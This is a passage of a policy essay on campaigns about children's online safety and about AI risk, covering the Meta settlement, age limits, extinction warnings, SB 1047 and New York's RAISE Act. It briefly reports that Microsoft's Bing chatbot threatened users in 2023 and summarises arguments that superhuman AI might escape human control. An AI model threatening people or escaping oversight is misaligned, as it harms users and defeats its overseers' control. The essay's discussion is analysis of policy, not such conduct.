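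Children's mental health became the main message in 2021. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) reports that in May 2021, 44 attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, urged Facebook to drop its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before leaving. In one slide, company researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook paused its plan for the children's version that month.

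The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It said that on the other 11 issues in the research, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. The company's point about the evidence was fair, since a survey of users' beliefs cannot establish what caused their distress. But the documents showed that the company had studied a possible danger to children and kept the results to itself.

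Haugen's documents also covered misinformation, incitement to ethnic violence and lenient treatment of famous users, but politicians responded most to the part about teenagers. In November 2021 a bipartisan group of states opened an investigation of Instagram, and in October 2023 many of them sued Meta together in federal court. Nine more attorneys general sued in their own states' courts, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

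The 2026 settlement roughly indicates how much the change of message mattered. Minnesota will receive at least $214 million for the claims about children, and $8.5 million for those about Cambridge Analytica and similar data sharing. The legal claims differ, so the 25-to-1 ratio does not directly measure public concern. The older complaints have also succeeded in court since the settlement. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports a verdict that Meta wilfully lied 26 times about matters including privacy, hate speech and misinformation.

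### Why Congress stalled and schools moved

The Kids Online Safety Act, which two senators introduced in 2022, would have required platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to children such as eating disorders and depression, a legal obligation known as a *duty of care*. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. A House committee approved a changed version, but House leaders never held a vote on it, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

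Meta and other companies lobbied against the bill. Some civil liberties groups and conservatives also opposed it, because they feared that officials would use the duty of care to press platforms into hiding lawful material, for example about sexuality or abortion. People who agreed that children need protection turned out to disagree about who should decide what harms them.

The same clause divided Congress again in 2026. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that in June the House voted 267 to 117 for its own bill, which would require platforms only to have "reasonable policies" on certain harms. The law professor Mary Graw Leary said the bill would shield companies facing lawsuits over harm to children. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved the stricter bill (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026).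 By mid-November senators were looking to use the annual defence bill to pass a narrower measure, which would make it easier for victims of online sexual exploitation to sue platforms (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

Politicians can also trade their support for a popular bill for something else they want. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating to support the Kids Online Safety Act in return for blocking state AI laws. The deal would have given campaigners for children a law but set back people campaigning on AI, so allied groups would benefit from agreeing in advance which trades to refuse.

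School phone bans spread much faster. Florida passed the first statewide law in 2023, and by the end of 2025 more than 30 states had laws or policies restricting phones at school. In Pew Research Center polls, support for banning phones in class rose from 68 percent of adults in 2024 to 74 percent in 2025. A phone ban does not regulate any company's speech, so the free-speech objections that stopped federal bills hardly apply. Teachers can enforce it, and it removes everyone's phone at once, so no pupil has to be the only one offline.

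The benefits of phone bans look modest. A study of 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools found that mental wellbeing was no better at schools that restricted phones. In a large Florida school district, the economists David Figlio and Umut Özek found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban and test scores were slightly higher in the second. These findings support bans as a way to improve lessons, but give little reason to expect them to reduce depression.

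### The trials of 2026

Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. So lawyers for families and states sued over design features of the apps, such as endless feeds and frequent notifications, and over what the companies had said about safety. They emphasized the companies' internal documents, an approach they took from the tobacco cases.

The first verdicts came quickly. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the state of New Mexico won a verdict against Meta on 24 March, and that a Los Angeles jury found the next day that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child. The judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

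Some people who dislike Meta worried about these results. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) called Meta "a terrible company" but urged readers to think about what they were celebrating. Design is hard to separate from speech, because a feed is how a website publishes what its users write. A small site would also find it much harder than Meta to survive a lawsuit over its feed.

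The states' case avoided part of the scientific dispute. It rested on consumer protection laws and a federal law against collecting young children's data, as Bansal (2026) explains in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*. A state can show that a company misled parents, or gathered data on 11-year-olds without permission, even if social media has little effect on the average teenager. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. Eight days later, just after the head of Instagram began testifying, the states announced a settlement.

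The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18. They get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am. Meta must also hide the number of likes from them, stop notifications during school hours and offer a feed that does not use an algorithm to target them. An independent auditor will check compliance. Minnesota's announcement calls the time limit a "hard cap", but California's says a parent can lift it, so the limit's effect will depend heavily on how many parents do.

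Under the settlement, Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if competitors accept similar terms. Georgia's attorney general called it the largest state consumer settlement outside tobacco. The full sum averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, so the design changes may matter more than the money.

If TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat adopt comparable terms, the daily limit falls to one hour per platform and the night block grows to nine hours. Meta wants them to join. Its chief legal officer said "we need an industry-wide solution" because teenagers move easily between apps (MLex, 2026). A company that has to accept a limit gains if its rivals face the same one, as DuPont did with CFCs. Teenagers may gain too, since a limit on one app helps them much less if their friends meet on another.

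### Australia's age limit

Australia went further, passing a national age limit for social media in November 2024. The campaign had grown quickly that year after the premier of South Australia, Peter Malinauskas, promised a state law. His wife had urged him to act after reading *The Anxious Generation*, a new book by the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Newspapers and parents' groups then took up the cause. A poll shortly before the national vote found that 77 percent of Australians supported the law. More than 140 academics and other experts had signed a letter calling an age limit too blunt.

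Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Only companies can be fined, up to A$49.5 million, and not children or parents. Parents cannot exempt their children, which makes the law closer to a collective exit than the Meta settlement is.

Denmark and Malaysia announced age limits for social media before Australia's took effect, so before anyone could see whether it worked. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have since moved towards similar laws, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

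The first evaluations are discouraging. That article describes a study by the University of Newcastle in Australia, which followed adolescents from before the law until three months after it. Between 15 and 19 percent reported using fake accounts. Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) covers research by eSafety, the national internet regulator, which blamed the companies for weak age checks and found that parents had become less aware of what their children did online. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports a third study, from James Cook and Deakin universities, which compared teenagers in July 2026 with a different group from February 2024.

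| Study | Participants | Still on social media | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Newcastle | 408 people aged 12 to 17 | More than 85% of under-16s | Little overall |
| eSafety | Children aged 10 to 15 | More than 8 in 10 | Most used it as often as before |
| James Cook and Deakin | 136 people aged 14 and 15 | 105 of 136 (77%) had kept or made an account | Daily use similar to the earlier group |

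Meta says it has removed more than 1.5 million accounts belonging to under-16s, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia's social media ban* (2026). But the number of removed accounts is a poor measure of how many children have left. In the smallest study, 57 of the 136 teenagers had lost an account, and most of the group still had at least one. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. Drinking ages do restrain some teenagers, but they have been in place for decades, long enough to influence what parents and shopkeepers accept.

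These results are better evidence of how well the law was enforced than of whether leaving social media helps children. The students in the American experiment imagined a campus where most people had left. In Australia about four in five children stayed, so a child who obeyed the law would have been left out, as those students feared. The Newcastle researchers also warned that the full effects may take years to appear. A fairer test would need age checks that keep most of a school class off the apps.

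### What the evidence on harm shows

Haidt and Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause of a decline in teenagers' mental health. In a US government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2011 to 29 percent in 2021. The rise began as smartphones spread, and several other rich countries saw similar trends. Haidt and Twenge also point to experiments in which people felt better after giving up social media.

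Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* in 2024 that Haidt had mistaken correlation for cause. She argued that many studies that follow young people over time find small or mixed effects, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more. She worried that blaming phones would distract governments from other causes and from the shortage of mental health care.

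In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, two psychologists in Britain, measured the correlation between adolescents' use of digital technology and their wellbeing. Researchers can analyse the same survey in thousands of reasonable ways, so the pair ran a very large number of these analyses on data from 355,358 adolescents. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing, only slightly more than eating potatoes did.

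Haidt and Twenge objected that this average mixed television with Instagram and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, Haidt puts the correlation at about 0.15 to 0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences it accounts for, so his figures amount to 2 to 4 percent. That share is five to ten times as large as Orben and Przybylski's, but still small. The two sides agree more than their public arguments suggest. In 2022 Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages, including 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys.

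Studies that try to establish cause also find small effects. When the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, the adults' wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores differ). Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different dates between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about the same amount. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined the results of 27 experiments and found a similar average effect, but could not rule out that the true effect was zero.

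Suppose that depressive symptoms follow a bell curve and that 12 percent of girls are above the threshold for depression. An effect of that size, if it worsened every girl's symptoms by 0.09 standard deviations, would raise the share to roughly 14 percent, or about 19,000 extra cases per million girls. Raising it to 29 percent would take a shift of about 0.62 standard deviations, seven times as large. So a small average effect can be a serious public health problem and still leave most of the increase unexplained.

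Haidt replies that a study that takes one person off an app measures the effect of leaving alone, and may miss the benefit of everyone leaving. This is a good reply, and the experiment on TikTok and Instagram supports it. The college study comes closer to measuring the effect on a whole community, but it involved young adults using an early version of Facebook on computers. Nobody has yet run a large, well-enforced trial in which whole groups of young teenagers leave together.

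### Whether the law moved too soon

Legislators acted before researchers had shown that social media caused most of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Whether that was justified depends on the rule. A school can end a phone ban in a week, and a pupil who cannot use TikTok in class loses very little. Stopping notifications at night also does little harm. Even Odgers's doubts are hardly a reason to reject such rules, as long as nobody presents the rules as a cure for depression.

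A ban on accounts needs stronger evidence. It can cut off teenagers who find support online that they lack at home, and enforcing it requires platforms to check ages, and so to collect more information about adults as well as children. The Australian law has so far had some of these drawbacks while keeping few children off the platforms. It was reasonable for one country to try a ban with a duty to study the results, but other countries had less reason to copy it before those results arrived. They could learn more by starting the rule in some regions before others, and by measuring sleep and mental health as well as the number of accounts.

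If teenage depression doesn't fall after age limits are introduced, voters who expected it to may conclude that the campaigners' warning was a false alarm, even if the real problem was poor enforcement. A more modest claim, such as that the companies hid what they knew about risks to children, would not depend on the limits working.

### What campaigners gained by focusing on children

Focusing the campaign on children made it easier to build a majority. Nearly all the states joined the settlement with Meta, including some that disagree on almost every other internet issue. Bereaved parents could describe a particular loss, while nobody could describe one caused by a leaked list of Facebook likes. The focus also weakened the argument from personal freedom, because most people already accept that the law should treat a 13-year-old differently from an adult.

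In return, campaigners gave up much of what they had wanted in 2018. The settlement's new protections cover only people under 18, although adults may find an endless feed just as hard to stop scrolling. The age limits do little about misinformation or the power of a few companies, and the age checks work against privacy, so the new campaign can conflict with the old one. Roll Call quotes Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warning that the House bill would push services to collect more information about age.

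The same focus on children would mislead if they are easy to sympathise with but not the main people at risk. A rule protecting them could satisfy the public and leave the larger danger in place, as happened after the American ban on CFC sprays. The Senate's 2026 package, for example, would require AI companies to offer family accounts for chatbots. That may help parents, but it would do nothing to stop an adult from using a model to break into a hospital's computers.

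Before focusing on one group of victims, a campaigner can estimate how much of the total harm would remain under a rule that protected that group completely. If most of it would remain, the group may still be a good place to start, but the first bill should include a measure that reaches beyond that group, such as a duty to publish safety research on all users.

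## Warning about AI before the harm could be seen, 2014 to 2025

The people who first warned that AI might escape human control were worried about machines that did not exist yet, so they had no victims who could tell legislators about the harm, as bereaved parents could with social media. The AI industry was still small when these warnings began, but it already had rich owners. Google bought DeepMind, a British AI company, in January 2014.

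### From a book to a call for prohibition

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might be impossible to control and might pursue goals that left no room for human survival. He wrote mainly for academics and technologists, because he wanted them to work out how to control such a machine before anyone could build one. He did not campaign for a law. The book's influential readers included Elon Musk, who wrote in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

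The next warning came from AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do". More than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge research centre. The signatories included DeepMind's three founders and the heads of Facebook's AI laboratory and of the chipmaker Nvidia. On 15 January, Musk announced $10 million for research grants, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. That December, he and Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI, partly because they feared that others would develop AI unsafely. OpenAI is now one of the companies that campaigners want to regulate.

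By 2023 millions of people had used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. On 22 March, in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), researchers and public figures called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused. Musk, who had signed it, announced a new AI company in July.

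On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes the group's director, Dan Hendrycks, who argued that it was not too early to set up institutions, since few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. That autumn President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety. ChatGPT would probably have prompted some official action even without the statement. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

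The last and most demanding of the five warnings came in October 2025, when scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, among the signatories. More than 134,000 people eventually signed, four times as many as had signed the pause letter. No government had adopted the ban by the end of 2025.

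Company leaders signed statements that asked for research, or for the risk to be made a priority without proposing a rule. The heads of the three leading laboratories did not sign the calls for a pause or a ban. An executive's signature on a general warning is therefore weak evidence that the company will accept a limit. The signature can still be useful, because it makes it harder for the company to call the danger imaginary later.

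### Why the early warnings went to experts

Until 2023, most people who worried about human extinction from AI did not try to win over the public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, had mostly done research and spoken to people who might do technical work on the problem (MIRI, 2024). Its staff thought nobody knew how to control a superhuman machine, so they needed mathematicians more than they needed protesters.

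People concerned about AI also had reasons for not asking anyone to slow down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected the ones she had heard from others. They feared that a campaign would mainly slow the more careful American companies and let reckless ones get ahead. They thought it hopeless to convince AI professors, let alone the public, and expected regulators to understand too little to write good rules. Many also had friends in AI companies and wanted to keep their goodwill.

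Grace thought her colleagues had dismissed the idea too quickly. They were willing to take on the enormous task of designing a safe superhuman machine, but thought it absurdly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning. One of her examples also shows that caution can do harm. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

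MIRI changed course in 2023, partly because the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than it had expected. At a Senate forum, the majority leader asked participants how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. This reaction shows how little the experts knew about an audience they had hardly addressed, though it does not prove that a public campaign would have worked in 2015, when people had no ChatGPT to try. Even then, testing the public's reaction with a few polls and sample messages would have cost very little.

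The short online essay *Too Early does not preclude Too Late* argues that the book *Superintelligence* came too early but not too late. It says later campaigns have been both too early and too late, because the arguments are still too abstract for most people, while the companies are already powerful and their products useful. One reader replied that "too early" could become "right on time" very quickly, so campaigners should prepare their arguments before the first serious scare.

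### The argument that no alarm would ring

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there would be no clear sign that dangerous AI was close. Some researchers thought they could wait for such a sign. By artificial general intelligence, Yudkowsky meant, roughly, AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking.

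Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people who see smoke hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

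Yudkowsky thought that progress in AI would only ever produce ambiguous signs of danger. Whenever a computer did something impressive, sceptics could say the task had turned out to be easier than it looked, as they had after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Experts could not be relied on to see a breakthrough coming either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. When Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI surely could not do within two years, they fell silent, and only two then offered an answer.

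Events have supported about half of this argument. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made it respectable to discuss extinction, and each signatory of the May 2023 statement could see that hundreds of others were worried too. But people still did not agree that it was time to act. Yann LeCun, who had signed the 2015 letter as Facebook's head of AI, publicly ridiculed the idea that AI would take over the world.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. Campaigners can do something similar by getting companies or officials to agree in advance what they will do if a model passes a particular test, since they will find it harder to dismiss a result they have promised to act on.

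### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

The 2023 warnings annoyed many people who worked on harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. They argued that talk of extinction distracted from these problems and suited AI companies, which would rather discuss a distant catastrophe than their current products.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim. The experiments included 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about its immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various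 outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The table shows how the items about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Scale | First test (February or May 2024) | Repeat (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
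| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result fits the distraction theory. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and disappeared in the larger repeat study. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

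However, reading five headlines once is very different from months of news coverage, and the experiments measured what individuals think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open whether extinction warnings affect funding or regulators' attention. The evidence on those effects is mixed. At Britain's 2023 summit, three of the four discussions about risk concerned extreme dangers, but Biden's order also covered discrimination, fraud and privacy. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million in August 2023, more than it had given in the previous four years combined.

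Critics also say that extinction warnings attract investors by making AI seem more powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry.

Extinction warnings may also worry people without moving them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, reported similar results from a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm from AI scored 100 and extinction 14.

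Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that some people worried about extinction had avoided issues such as job loss because they thought these might push the risk of extinction out of legislation. That could still happen. A campaign can recruit people through their worry about jobs, but a law about jobs will not necessarily make a powerful model safer.

### The risk of crying wolf

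In 2023 some people who feared that AI could cause human extinction worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, the public would spend those years enjoying useful products without a catastrophe. By 2028 the scientists and politicians who had spoken up would look silly, and campaigners would find it harder to win support again as the danger became real. People with this worry advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to stay on good terms with those working on present harms.

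Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would think the warnings foolish, and that it would do enough ordinary damage to keep people uneasy. The sceptics answered that impressive products might reassure people, because a model that is useful every day does not feel dangerous.

So far the replies look stronger on public opinion. In the poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in May 2023, 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. By October 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, and some company leaders were calling for a slowdown. The questions differ, so the figures don't show a trend, but they give no sign that the public felt misled. In March 2025, 37 percent told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned about the narrower risk that AI could end the human race.

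Officials were less patient. In August 2025, after OpenAI released a new model that improved less than some had expected, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He was attacking predictions of a sudden leap in ability, which many who signed the warnings had never made. Opponents can always treat the boldest forecast as if everyone had made it. In the timing model, early warnings seem to have reduced campaigners' later chance with voters only a little, but they reduced their chance with the administration that took office in 2025 by more.

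### Evidence before rules

Opponents of early rules often said they wanted evidence first. In 2024 the California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues objected to a state AI safety bill, saying there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. That year seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, took the more careful position that the risk should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers want to make a "highly committal" rule.

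Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies decide what to disclose, and much of the evidence will never exist unless someone requires it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because opponents could later use the documents in court. Slow social effects are harder to study than a model's test scores, and a long run without accidents proves little about the risk of a rare disaster.

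Casper and colleagues separate rules about what companies may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from rules about how they do it, such as requirements to register large models or report accidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone the first kind, but they think it is a reason to introduce the second. They list 15 measures of the second kind. In February 2025 the European Union had nine of them fully in place, while the United States and Britain each had one, a government institute that studies AI.

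They also compare the demand for evidence with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and point out that 5 of the 17 researchers had business affiliations that their article did not disclose. The comparison is only partly fair. When cigarette makers asked for more proof in the 1960s, doctors could already count the deaths from smoking. Nobody had comparable evidence for extinction by AI in 2024, so a person could sincerely ask for more.

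The best argument for waiting is that a rule based on a guess may control the wrong thing. Many proposals apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power, but a smaller model built for biology might be more dangerous. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to first establish the *marginal risk*, meaning how much danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing computers. Without that comparison, a rule might restrict AI while leaving people an equally good way to cause the same harm without it. Europe's long argument over GM crops shows how hard it can be to correct a broad rule later.

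These objections are much weaker against a duty to report accidents. Casper and colleagues go too far in calling the cost of registering models practically negligible, since paperwork burdens small firms more, but a government can exempt those firms. Someone who wants evidence but opposes every rule that would produce it is in practice asking for delay. As with tobacco, campaigners can ask what result would be enough, who will produce it and by when.

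### The veto of SB 1047

Lofgren opposed SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. Both houses passed it by large majorities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, saying that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and so could give people a false sense of security.

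Polls commissioned by supporters of SB 1047 had found broad approval for the bill, while a Chamber of Commerce poll with different wording found more people against it than for it. The industry was divided and had lost in the legislature, but it now needed to persuade only the governor. Public concern had been wide enough to help pass the bill, but whichever poll was right, few Californians were likely to choose their next governor because of it, so a veto carried little political risk.

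### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the companies' position changed, because many now wanted a law. The House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws. Large technology companies and investors had argued that they could not follow fifty sets of rules. In the Senate, supporters tied the freeze to federal money for broadband.

Republican governors, attorneys general of both parties and children's groups opposed the freeze, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and musicians who feared that AI would copy their voices. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the two senators who had introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety, but then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

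The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the freeze, because even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort for it, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. But the companies had failed to get a law through a Congress that was friendly to them. Most of their opponents were defending children, artists or the rights of states, while some were worried about extinction. People who feared a catastrophe could still try to pass state laws, largely because groups with other concerns had opposed the freeze.

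### The laws in California and New York

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended more transparency and a system for reporting accidents in June 2025. Wiener used these ideas in a new bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
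|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Large developers publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |

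The demand for evidence therefore delayed legislation by a year, but the law that California then passed produces evidence. It leaves out the first bill's audits and duty of care. During that year, the length of tasks that AI models could complete roughly tripled, based on the trend that METR measured. The first defeat did not ruin the campaigners' second attempt, and it may have made the milder bill look reasonable.

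New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Under the law, developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours.

Both laws suggest that by late 2025 the industry could no longer easily stop disclosure rules in large Democratic states, but could still weaken them. The industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. In December, eight days before Hochul announced that she would sign the act, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still needed judges or Congress to block these laws, which the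 Senate had refused to do in July.

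## Choosing between a public campaign and quiet work with officials

Companies tend to lose influence over the rules on an issue as the public comes to care about it. Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarized his main finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". The pattern fits both the veto of SB 1047, which few voters were likely to punish, and the collapse of the freeze on state AI laws after a public outcry.

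### Why companies prefer quiet

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on buying and controlling companies in Europe and Japan. These rules affect whether investors can trade a firm like any other commodity or must respect its agreements with workers, but few voters take an interest in them. He used the term *quiet politics* for bargaining over such issues out of public view.

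Morgan and Ibsen (2021) explain in *Quiet Politics and the power of business* why quiet work with officials favours companies. Officials need technical knowledge that companies have, and they want companies to invest. Politicians have little reason to learn about a subject that no voter asks about. Once voters do ask, politicians hear from many other groups as well as companies, and a minister who sides with companies may lose votes.

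Executive pay became a public issue in Switzerland after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and people learned how much managers earned even when their companies failed. Campaigners collected the 100,000 signatures they needed for a national vote, and in March 2013, 67.9 percent of voters approved their proposal despite opposition from business. But a scandal that draws public attention to an issue also weakens the companies' case, so it is hard to tell how much each effect contributed to the result.

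Large Danish unions, like companies, prefer to work quietly. They negotiate privately with employers, and members have rejected some of the resulting deals after the media and rival unions publicised who would lose from them.

### When companies win in public

Businesses sometimes win even when an issue attracts a lot of public attention. Swiss companies defeated a proposed inheritance tax by warning that investment would leave the country. Morgan and Ibsen also describe how German banks helped to loosen European rules on how much capital they must hold, by arguing that strict rules would reduce lending to small firms. In both cases, companies persuaded other people that the policy would hurt them too. British companies tried this before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, but they disagreed among themselves, and opponents dismissed their warnings as "Project Fear".

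Public attention to one issue can also leave another to be settled in private. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán campaigned loudly on nationalism and immigration while his government kept making deals with foreign carmakers. Many Hungarians resented foreign banks after the financial crisis, and his government taxed those banks heavily. Anger at AI companies could similarly stop data centres while leaving the rules for testing models to private negotiation.

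Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argued that public attention restrains companies only if people learn roughly the same facts, and that audiences who follow different news outlets increasingly don't. He also observed that populist attacks on experts deprive companies of one of their main advantages. These attacks can also hurt campaigners who rely on scientists.

### Losing control of the subject

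A public campaign helps a group with little money because news coverage is free, but journalists decide what the coverage is about. Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, blocked roads, interrupted sports matches and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that the group got far more press coverage from 2022 to 2025 than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, which are much larger.

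Much of that coverage was about the protesters. A news database labelled more of the articles "civil unrest" than anything else, and "tennis" came up almost as often as "climate change". The *Daily Mail* used the term "eco-zealots" in 792 of its 2,506 articles mentioning the group.

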